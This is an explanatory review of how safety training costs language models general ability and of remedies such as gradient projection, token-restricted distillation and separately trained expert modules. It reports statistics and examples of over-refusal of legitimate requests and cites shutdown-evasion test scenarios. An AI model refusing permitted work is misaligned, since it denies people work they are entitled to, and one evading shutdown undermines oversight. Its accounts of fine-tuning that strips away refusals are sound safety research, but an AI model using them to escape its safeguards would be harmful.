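# Modular training and context-specific fine-tuning as ways to keep language models both versatile and safe

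## Why general ability and safety compete inside one model

A large language model takes in a passage of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. The model uses the same weights to write a poem, correct a spreadsheet formula and decline to help with a nerve agent. Safety training therefore changes weights that other abilities depend on, and any later training changes the weights behind the model's safe behavior.

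Researchers have tried two broad remedies. The first is to train or store parts of the model separately, so that safety and ability no longer share all their weights. The second is to make the model's behaviour depend on the user, task or deployment, so that one set of rules doesn't have to suit everyone.

### How developers train a model

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the amount of training data for a model of about 375 billion weights. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Pretraining takes most of the computing and supplies most of what the model knows. In mid-training, the model continued to practice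 next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with more long documents, worked reasoning and instructions.

The term "mid-training" has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised text with general text. When they switched small models entirely to code or mathematics, the models ended up worse both at that speciality and at predicting ordinary web text than models that had kept some web text in the mix.

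Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a checker or a model of human preferences scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers run the two in that order, but the K2-Horizon team ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies of its largest model, merged the copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Safety training usually happens during post-training, and its simplest form is fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals.

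### How one kind of training disturbs another

Every stage works by the same small operation. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and a training step moves all the weights slightly the opposite way. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the gradient of the safety loss and $\eta$ for the step size, the step is

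$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, ask what this step does to some other skill, such as following formatting instructions, which has its own loss and its own gradient $g_{\text{gen}}$. For a small step, the loss on that skill changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{gen}}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle,$$

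where the angle brackets mean: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. A positive sum means that the safety step happens to help the other skill. A sum of zero means that the skill is unaffected, to a first approximation. A negative sum means that the skill gets worse, even though no example in the safety batch had anything to do with it. Nothing in a batch of harmful requests and refusals pushes back, because the batch contains no formatting tasks on which the damage would show.

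Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much general predictive skill a model can lose in fine-tuning. One term in the bound depends on the directions of the gradients, and another grows with their squared size. A long or forceful run of training can therefore damage old skills even where the directions do not conflict. This damage is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when developers train a model further on something else.

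Sun and colleagues tested whether conflicting gradients cause the trade-off by removing the conflict during training. Before each safety step, they subtracted the part of the safety gradient that lay along gradients from general-ability examples. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, ordinary safety fine-tuning cut an instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3. With the subtraction, that score fell only to 63.0, but a score for refusing harmful requests was 87.4 instead of 90.5. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same method recovered only about a third of the loss in instruction following. That fits their caveat that conflicting gradients are one cause among several, including the choice of data, the training settings and the sensitivity of the tests.

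The conflict also seems to be concentrated in certain parts of the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) maps it across a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When the same number of weights were trained, safety training on low-conflict heads improved safety as much as training on high-conflict heads, with much less loss of ability. If the conflict is concentrated in particular weights, using separate weights for general ability and safety is at least worth trying.

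A cheaper defence is to mix general examples into the safety data. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, attached new trainable weights to a finished 7-billion-weight model and fine-tuned on safety examples. The starting model scored 48.9 on chat. The version trained on safety examples alone scored 19.8, and mixing general data back in raised that to 38.1, while the safety score dropped from 96.9 to 94.6. (Some of the gap in chat is ability that the new weights never had, since they started from a copy of the model that had not yet been through post-training.)

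Later training can also damage safety, and far more abruptly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until it carried out none of the harmful requests in their test, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless instruction examples. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, rose to 60% in the version with the most safety training and to 86% in a version with less. In the second version, a broad knowledge score also fell from 66 to 52, so their description of the loss of general ability as mild is generous for Llama. The contrast is clearer in Qwen2.5-7B, where harmful compliance rose from 0% to 72% while the same knowledge score fell by three points.

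Conflicting gradients do not explain this collapse. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the model still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests internally, but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns this recognition into refusal. Two results support this explanation. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing over complying, and fine-tuning on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so it is unclear whether much larger models are this brittle.

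Ordinary development may do the same thing more slowly. Morrison and colleagues point out that safety, unlike mathematics and code, has no reward that can be checked automatically. Developers therefore teach safety in supervised fine-tuning, then update the same weights with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The evidence that this weakens safety is indirect. Models trained in the usual sequence scored one to four points lower on safety than a model whose subjects the researchers trained separately.

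### Removing an ability, or training a model not to use it

Versatility is how well one model performs across many unrelated tasks, including open-ended conversation and writing. Controllability is how reliably a developer, or an operator who builds a service on the model, can set and later change what the model will and will not do in a given setting.

A developer who wants a model not to help with bioweapons can train it to refuse, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper around abilities that remain intact. The findings of Guo and colleagues are consistent with this, though in their models the recognition of harm remains too. The argument should not be treated as a general rule. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation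 failures, accepts that researchers have found components tied to refusal in particular models, but says this does not make safety as a whole an added-on filter.

The alternative is to make sure the model lacks the ability. Unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge, has a poor record. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that hostile fine-tuning can often recover what unlearning had suppressed. Data filtering leaves selected material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights and found that the missing ability stayed suppressed through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore it.

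Filtering training data has its own drawbacks. Unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) observes, so removing whole documents also removes useful material. A model connected to a search tool may also look up what its developers filtered out. Filtering is also hard to reverse, because a vetted vaccine laboratory cannot switch on knowledge that the model never acquired. A model that has the knowledge but is trained to refuse might answer the laboratory, but it might also answer anyone else who finds the right wording. Filtering therefore restricts a model more robustly than refusal training but leaves it less adaptable. Some of the methods in later sections aim to avoid this tradeoff by keeping the knowledge in weights that a developer can remove.

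### Why one number cannot settle the matter

The standard measure of what safety training costs is the alignment tax, which some papers call the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as a subtraction:

$$\text{alignment tax} = \text{general-ability score before safety training} - \text{score after}.$$

A positive result from this subtraction means a loss. Some papers use the term differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable, while *EvalSafetyGap* takes the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall. The subtraction is the better definition because it lets experiments determine the size and even the sign of the tax.

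*K2-Horizon* uses the same term for a different problem, over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request. Over-refusal needs its own measure because a model can keep all its skills and still decline to use them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the problem to safety training. Harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless words and phrasings, and the model learns to associate these with refusal too. It then refuses innocent requests that contain them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report that Llama-3-8B declined to help build a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

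Which requests count as legitimate is debatable. Most tests use only plainly safe requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that a model also errs when it refuses to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule if it hasn't considered whether the rule deserves obedience.

Suppose safety training lowers a model's general score from 70 to 66, cuts its harmful compliance from 40% to 5%, and raises its over-refusal from 2% to 12%. The alignment tax is the 4-point drop in general score. Whether the new model is an improvement depends first on who uses it. Of 10,000 requests to a homework service, perhaps 100 are harmful, and the training reduces the number of these the model carries out from 40 to 5. Refusals among the 9,900 legitimate requests rise from 198 to 1,188, which is about 28 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. On a service where half of the 10,000 requests are harmful,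 the same percentages prevent 1,750 harmful answers and add 500 refusals of legitimate requests.

Even those ratios don't account for how bad each outcome is, so thirty-five insults count the same as thirty-five usable weapon recipes. The 4-point drop is also ambiguous. An average can fall by 4 points because every skill got slightly worse or because one skill got much worse. A test may also score a needless refusal as a wrong answer, which makes a model that is less willing to answer look less capable.

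Real models show the same problem. *K2-Horizon* compares its largest model with its predecessor, K2-V2, on nearly 90 safety tasks, and both average 0.901 on a scale where higher is better. The older model scores higher on resisting jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safety training), 0.967 against 0.918, but lower on answering harmless requests that look risky, 0.637 against 0.800. *K2-Horizon* warns against reading either average as "safer".

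Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, so models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to comply with fewer harmful ones.

On one of four test sets, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of legitimate requests but gave unsafe answers to 30% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests but refused 11% of legitimate ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures, while Airavata-7B refused 41% of legitimate requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

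*Blind Refusal* cites an earlier study of 32 leading systems that found a correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal, which seems to show the opposite. Part of the difference is probably that the studies tested different models. Airavata, a small Indian-language model, both answers unsafe requests and refuses safe ones, and a few models like it are enough to erase a correlation that holds among better-resourced ones. Qwen-2.5-7B is more encouraging because it does well on both measures, which shows that the trade-off isn't universal.

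### Separation by weights and separation by context

Separation by weights gives different jobs to different parts of the model. A module is a set of weights with a distinct job, which a developer can train, replace or switch off without touching the rest. Two kinds of component come up repeatedly:

- An expert is one of several parallel blocks inside a layer of a so-called mixture-of-experts model, and a router is the small component that decides which experts process each token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 such experts in most layers and sends each token to 8 of them. These experts divide the work however training happens to divide it. In the model that Morrison and colleagues built, each expert has an assigned subject, one of them safety, and only experts of this sort are modules in the sense above.
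- A LoRA adapter is a small trainable addition to weights that otherwise stay frozen. In place of changing a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights directly, the developer trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape and adds that product to the block. At a thickness ("rank") of 32, this means training 1/64 as many numbers, and the developer can detach them afterwards.

Fine-tuning a model through a small set of added weights can still make it less safe. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their most heavily safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmless examples, it complied with harmful requests 11% of the time if they used LoRA adapters and 60% if they didn't. With 5,000 examples, the rate with adapters rose to 31%.

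To separate behavior by context, a developer can train one model, with the same weights for every setting, to read a description of its setting, such as a children's tutor or a hospital pharmacy, and follow the rules for that setting. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune a whole copy of the model for a single setting. Separation by context combines easily with separation by module. For example, an operator's verified identity might determine which modules the model runs with.

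Five questions apply to every method of either kind.

1. What ability does the model keep? The answer needs scores for separate skills, with conversation and writing among them.
2. What harm does the method prevent? Here the measuring instrument matters. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two automated judges agreed closely on over-refusal and much less on harmful compliance, and tests with a fixed list of prompts flatter a model that real attackers would probe and adapt to.
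3. What does the model wrongly refuse?
4. Does safety survive further training, both the hostile kind and the routine updates that every deployed model receives?
5. What does the method cost to train and run? In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, plain safety fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes, their gradient subtraction 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. Separate experts add weights, and so running costs, with every new subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts engineering complexity as part of the safety tax as well, on the ground that developers are likelier to adopt a technique that fits the pipeline they already have.

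## What safety training costs in general ability

Since 2022, developers have had methods that limit the alignment tax (the general ability lost to safety training) and need few extra resources. Recent ones have cut the measured loss in some small models to less than a point. Modular methods, which train safety and ability separately, are worth the extra work only if they reduce the loss further or offer another benefit.

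### Two early remedies

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, lost some general ability when OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI reduced the loss by continuing some pretraining during the reinforcement learning. This combined gradients that pushed the model towards answers people preferred with gradients from predicting the next token of ordinary text. Sun and colleagues point out that such mixing gives the developer another ratio to tune.

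Lin and colleagues later compared several remedies. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, they found that reinforcement learning from human feedback cost models some ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, and that merging did most to limit the loss. Merging takes a weighted average of the model's weights before and after training:

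$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}.$$

An $\alpha$ near 1 keeps most of the new behaviour, and an $\alpha$ near 0 restores most of the old abilities. The developer can try many values without retraining the model.

Both remedies for lost ability tend to make the model less safe. Sun and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 90.5 for refusing harmful requests and 57.3 for instruction following after plain safety fine-tuning. Averaging the weights raised instruction following to 61.7 but lowered the refusal score to 66.7. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data lowered both scores, to 70.4 for refusal and 53.4 for instruction following.

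### Large losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, can lose far more general ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One dataset, DirectRefusal, has the same short stretch of reasoning before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, has long reasoning about each request.

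| Model | Average on three reasoning tests (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had more than tripled the model's harmful compliance. DirectRefusal removed nearly all of it but left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary chat model it came from. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the model solved 12 before DirectRefusal and 4 after.

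Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model each lost about 15 points on graduate-level science questions after DirectRefusal training. SafeChain's effects varied more. One of the two models, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points, and its harmful compliance rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point, but its harmful compliance fell from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller drop than that of s1.1-32B.

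Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results don't establish this. DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking almost at once, which would hurt any model that depends on long reasoning. The researchers themselves suggested that the DeepSeek model may have lost so little ability with SafeChain because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain text, making it similar to the model's own output.

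### How much of the loss comes from the recipe

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation. Before training a model, they had it restate the reasoning and refusal in each safety example in its own words. They kept the original text if a restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task without doing it. They then trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, separately on the original and restated versions with identical settings.

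Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests. It averaged 18.5 after training on the original DirectRefusal data and 48.7 after training on the restated version. Its average safety score rose from 38.3 to 99.5 with the original data and to 96.3 with the restated data. The wording of the training examples therefore accounted for about three quarters of the drop in reasoning scores, while restating them gave up about 3 points of safety.

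The benefit varied between datasets. Restating R1-ACT, which has a fixed three-step structure, raised the reasoning average from 21.1 to 42.3 and left safety at 98.4. Restating STAR-1, whose examples reason from written policies, recovered only a fifth of the loss. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals, which suggests that much of a normal safety dataset harms general ability without adding much safety.

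This is good evidence that a large loss of general ability comes mostly from how the safety training is done, but it doesn't show that the loss can be eliminated. Even with the best of the three restated datasets, the model ended up 9 points below its starting score. The safety score also counts refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100.

Developers can also change the training method. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning only as a warm-up to teach the model to reason about safety. It then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and continues with reinforcement learning, using several rewards that software can verify.

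### Gradient projection step by step

The gradient subtraction that Sun and colleagues used, known as gradient projection, leaves the safety data alone and changes the update. Each stage of the procedure is simple:

1. Collect a small set of examples for each general ability worth protecting. Sun and colleagues found that 100 to 200 examples per ability were enough. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set.
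2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, written $u_1, u_2, \dots$, and drop any gradient that is nearly parallel to those already kept.
3. Compute the safety gradient on a batch of safety examples and subtract its component along each protected direction:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - \sum_j \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_j\rangle\, u_j.$$

4. Update the weights with $\tilde g$ in place of $g_{\text{safe}}$. Every few steps, recompute the protected directions, because they shift as the weights move.

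Take a model with only two weights and one ability to protect. Suppose the gradient for that ability is $g_{\text{gen}} = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the protected direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the safety gradient is $g_{\text{safe}} = (2, -4)$. Its component along $u$ is $2 \times 0.6 - 4 \times 0.8 = -2$, and subtracting that component gives

$$\tilde g = (2, -4) - (-2)(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4).$$

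This new gradient is perpendicular to $g_{\text{gen}}$, since $3 \times 3.2 - 4 \times 2.4 = 0$. With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary step would lower the safety loss by about 0.20 and raise the general loss by about 0.10. The projected step lowers the safety loss by about 0.16, four fifths as much, and leaves the general loss unchanged to a first approximation.

The subtraction in this example removes the whole component along $u$, even when that component would have helped the general ability. Protecting a second ability with a different gradient would also leave no way to update the model's two weights. A real model has billions of weights, so training can still change it while protecting many abilities, but projection protects only the abilities whose gradients the developer has computed.

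Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting a direction for helpfulness raised accuracy only to 1.9%, but adding a separate direction for truthfulness restored it to 3.4%. Accuracy fell to 1.5% when they computed the directions once and didn't refresh them.

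Supervised safety fine-tuning followed by preference training lowered Qwen's instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.9. Projection kept it at 64.0, with a slightly better refusal score. But projection did worse on a broad knowledge score, which fell from 73.5 to 72.1 without it and to 70.6 with it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction following fell from 67.3 to 43.3 without projection and to 57.7 with it, still a loss of nearly 10 points.

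Sun and colleagues' summary figure makes the method look better than these scores do. It is an average of percentage changes over ten tests, and with projection it rises from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. Most of that rise comes from SimpleQA, where the model's share of correct answers went from 0.5% to 3.0%. The researchers advise reading the individual results alongside the average.

### Protecting what each layer computes

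Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, project the safety gradient too, but they protect the outputs of the model's layers. Their method is called NSPO. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W$. The researchers ran 1,000 general examples (common sense, mathematics and code) through the model and recorded the inputs that reached each matrix, which form the columns of another matrix, $K$. If safety training changes $W$ by an amount $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K = 0$, then

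$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

and the layer gives the same output as before for every recorded input.

Niu and colleagues found such changes by identifying the directions that the recorded inputs hardly ever use and confining the safety gradient to those. Suppose that every general input to a layer has the form $(x, 0)$. Training may then alter only the weights that multiply the second number. This changes the layer's output for a harmful request that reaches it as $(x, 5)$, but not for general tasks. Real inputs use every direction at least slightly, so the researchers chose a cut-off below which a direction counts as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

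Niu and colleagues applied the projection during reinforcement learning, with a safety classifier scoring the model's answers. The projection replaced the penalty that developers normally add for drifting away from the starting model. On its own, that penalty preserved ability but gave up much of the safety gain, because it pulled the model back towards its less safe starting point. Training with the projection was also faster, with a step on Llama-3-8B-Instruct taking 85 seconds, compared with 108 for the standard method.

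On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, harmful compliance fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. None of Qwen's seven ability scores fell by as much as a tenth of a point. Llama's largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, the only one of the seven tests made up of open-ended requests with no set answer. (The text of the paper puts the largest loss at 2.67 points.)

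The projection lets a developer choose a better balance between safety and general ability than before, but it does not fully remove the trade-off. When the researchers recorded inputs from more general examples, fewer directions counted as unused, so the model kept more of its general ability but safety training worked less well. Raising the cut-off had the opposite effect.

### Training only the tokens that matter for refusal

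Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restrict the training signal to a small part of the vocabulary. They compare the model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding that direction to the activity at one layer produces a "teacher" that refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests. They then keep the 50 tokens whose next-token probability rises most consistently from the original model to the teacher. Using only the first token of each refusal gives words such as "Sorry", while using the first seven gives words from the reasons for refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

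A copy of the original model, the "student", next writes its own answers to just 100 harmful requests. At each position, training lowers

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)},$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens. Ordinary distillation would add up this quantity over the whole vocabulary. When Li and colleagues did that with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its average on mathematics and code was 41.1, compared with 44.9 for the restricted version. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the difference was less than a point.

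They also reran several older methods so that the results could be compared on one set of tests. BFPO trains on preference data with general data mixed in, and DPO-Mix trains on equal amounts of helpfulness and safety preferences.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful compliance (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: ability | Llama-3-8B: harmful compliance (%) | Llama-3-8B: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.6 | 68.9 | 3.8 | 63.6 |
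| DPO-Mix | 8.9 | 61.4 | 15.8 | 61.2 |
| BFPO | 3.8 | 69.5 | 2.5 | 63.0 |
| NSPO | 4.7 | 68.9 | 3.8 | 63.1 |
| SafeSteer | 1.5 | 69.2 | 3.5 | 63.2 |

SafeSteer did very well on Qwen but achieved little on Llama, where BFPO was safer at almost the same level of ability. Well-chosen general data is therefore still competitive with the more elaborate methods. DPO-Mix made both models less safe and less able, so the loss of ability was probably due to a poor training recipe rather than a tradeoff for safety.

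NSPO's results in the table contradict those its inventors reported. In this rerun, NSPO hardly changed either model, so preserving their general ability is little evidence in its favor. But Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and their starting Qwen model complied with only 5.0% of HarmBench requests, where Niu and colleagues had measured 13.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.1 on school mathematics when Niu's team trained it with W-DOOR, another older method, and 1.4 when Li's team did. Differences of that size suggest that settings matter at least as much as the choice of method. The claims for NSPO remain provisional until an independent group repeats the comparison.

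SafeSteer may also make models refuse harmless requests, because its teacher does. The seven safety tests would not detect this, since they contain only harmful or adversarial requests. A general increase in refusals would have shown up in the AlpacaEval score, which fell by 2 points on Qwen, but refusals limited to harmless requests that look risky probably would not.

The results in the table still set a demanding standard for modular methods. With 100 training examples and no extra weights to store or run, SafeSteer cut harmful compliance by two thirds on one popular model, with no measurable loss of ability. A module that only preserved benchmark scores would add little to that. To be more useful, it would have to keep safety intact through later training or make the model's behaviour easier to change.

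### Adding safety data during pretraining

Sun, Niu and Li all started with released chat models whose developers had already given them some safety training. They measured how much general ability the models lost through extra safety training, and the first round may reduce it more. *Alignment Pretraining* instead used models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of these models, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

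The researchers tested the models on scenarios that offer an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action, such as accepting or evading a shutdown. The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions from textbooks for which they had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The effect lasted after both models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with added documents 9%.

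The average over seven ability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45, or to 0.47 if the documents appeared only late in training. The researchers call this a minimal safety tax, which is fair for the average, but some scores fell further. Scores dropped from 0.85 to 0.74 on easy science questions and from 0.66 to 0.55 on everyday physical reasoning. Adding the documents late avoided most of the loss on easy science questions but lowered the broad knowledge score from 0.53 to 0.47. The researchers trained each model only once, using about 20,000 GPU-hours, so they could not tell how much of these differences was due to chance.

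A model that chooses the safe option between two described actions may also still comply with harmful requests. For example, it may predict that a good AI would accept being shut down, yet explain to a user how to make a poison. This kind of pretraining is better seen as a supplement to refusal training than as a substitute for it.

### Losses that the usual tests do not measure

Almost all these ability scores come from tasks with a correct answer. A model could keep all of them and still lose variety in its writing, for example by giving everyone who asks for a poem much the same one. To measure that loss, researchers would have to collect many answers to the same open-ended request, before and after safety training, and compare how much they vary. The ability tests that Huang, Sun, Niu and Li report don't do this. AlpacaEval comes closest, but it judges the quality of single answers. The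 SafeSteer results in the table come from runs in which the software always picked the most probable token, so repeated answers could not have differed.

There is reason to suspect that this training reduces general ability. The formula that Li and colleagues use penalises the student heavily for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, but hardly at all for neglecting tokens that the teacher considers likely. The student can therefore do well by settling on one of several good options. Li and colleagues chose the formula because one clear way of refusing is enough, but the same tendency would be a defect in story writing. Restricting training to 50 tokens may limit the effect, but this cannot be confirmed from the accuracy scores.

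Safety training can also make individual answers less useful without making them wrong. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, gave legitimate requests that look risky to four large models and to comparison models with their refusals removed. An automated judge chose the more helpful answer in each pair, and the study measured the loss in helpfulness as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the comparison model. On two of the three request sets, differences in refusal rates explained little of how this share varied between languages. When both models complied, the judge most often preferred an answer because it was more usable or covered more material.

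The study covered English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, safety training generally made answers less useful in the other languages than it did in English. In many cases it also reduced unsafe answers by less. The gaps were smaller for Llama-3.3-70B. For Qwen3-32B, the loss of usefulness was greater in English, where the judge preferred the comparison model in 57% of pairs, compared with an average of 48% across four other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training failing to take effect outside English, which leaves these users with more useful answers but also more exposed to harmful ones.

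Removing refusals might have changed the comparison models in other ways, so the researchers ran a control without that step. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then gave one 20,000 ordinary examples and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The loss was again largest in English, at 58% against an average of 42% for the same four languages. The control therefore supports the result for Qwen3, which was the exception, but the broader claim that non-English speakers lose more still depends on the models whose refusals were removed. All the safety examples were in English, so training probably changed English answers most, which could explain the Qwen3 pattern.

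## Training experts separately and joining them

If safety training damages other skills by changing weights they also use, a developer can give each subject its own set of weights, train each set separately and join them at the end. The weights that specialise in refusing and those that specialise in mathematics are then trained only on their own data, even if the developer adds more mathematics training later. However, sets that were never trained together may work badly once joined.

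### From Branch-Train-Merge to FlexOlmo

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) copied a language model several times and trained each copy on a different kind of text, such as scientific or legal writing. They then combined the copies' predictions. Copies trained on random slices of the data did poorly as a group, so the benefit depended on specialisation and not just on having several models.

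*Branch-Train-MiX* (BTX, 2024) combined the copies into one model. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself. BTX places the feed-forward networks of all the copies side by side as experts, averages the remaining weights, adds a router and fine-tunes the joined model on all the data. This fine-tuning partly brings back the old problem, because every kind of data can again change every weight.

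*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the joint stage so that organisations such as hospitals could contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each contributor starts from the same public model and builds a version with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward network. The contributor freezes one copy and all the attention weights, then trains the other copy on private data. Every contributor trains its new expert alongside the same frozen public expert, which makes the new experts easier to combine even though they were never trained together.

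The router needs no joint training either. Each expert $E_i$ has its own list of numbers $r_i$, which begins as an average summary of documents from that expert's subject. For a token with internal representation $x$, the router computes a score $r_i \cdot x$ for every expert, keeps the experts with the highest scores and converts the scores into positive weights $w_i$. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i w_i\,E_i(x).$$

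Adding an expert means adding its list to the router, and removing the expert means deleting the list.

With experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the joined model averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A version that was trained without the frozen anchor and lacked the other routing aids scored 38.8. Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on all the data at once. It scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing. With twice as much, enough to train on as much data as the separate experts had, it scored 51.5, a modest 3.7 points above the joined model.

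Freezing the shared layers also means that only the news expert learns from the news data, so deleting that expert removes everything the model learned from that data. When Shi and colleagues did this, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. They suggest handling toxic text the same way, since it helps researchers build toxicity detectors but is unsuitable for a public service.

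### How Branch-Adapt-Route works

FlexOlmo's experts learned by predicting text, as in pretraining. Morrison and colleagues tried to extend the approach to post-training and found that freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model's reward stayed flat. An expert for tool use (writing structured calls to other software) scored 20.3 with the embeddings and output layer frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. Those layers convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, and tool calls use special tokens that the original model had not been trained on.

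Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), therefore unfreezes the shared weights gradually:

1. Start with a finished chat model. For each new subject, build a version with two experts per layer. The anchor is a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward network. The trainable expert starts from an earlier copy, taken before post-training, so that old habits of behaviour do not constrain it.
2. Train each expert through whichever stages its subject needs. Mathematics and code go through mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Tool use and safety have only supervised fine-tuning.
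3. Freeze all shared weights during mid-training. Unfreeze the embeddings and output layer for fine-tuning, and everything shared, including attention, for reinforcement learning. The anchor stays frozen throughout.
4. Put the anchor and all the new experts into one model. Where separate training has left different versions of a shared weight, use their average.
5. Freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every subject.

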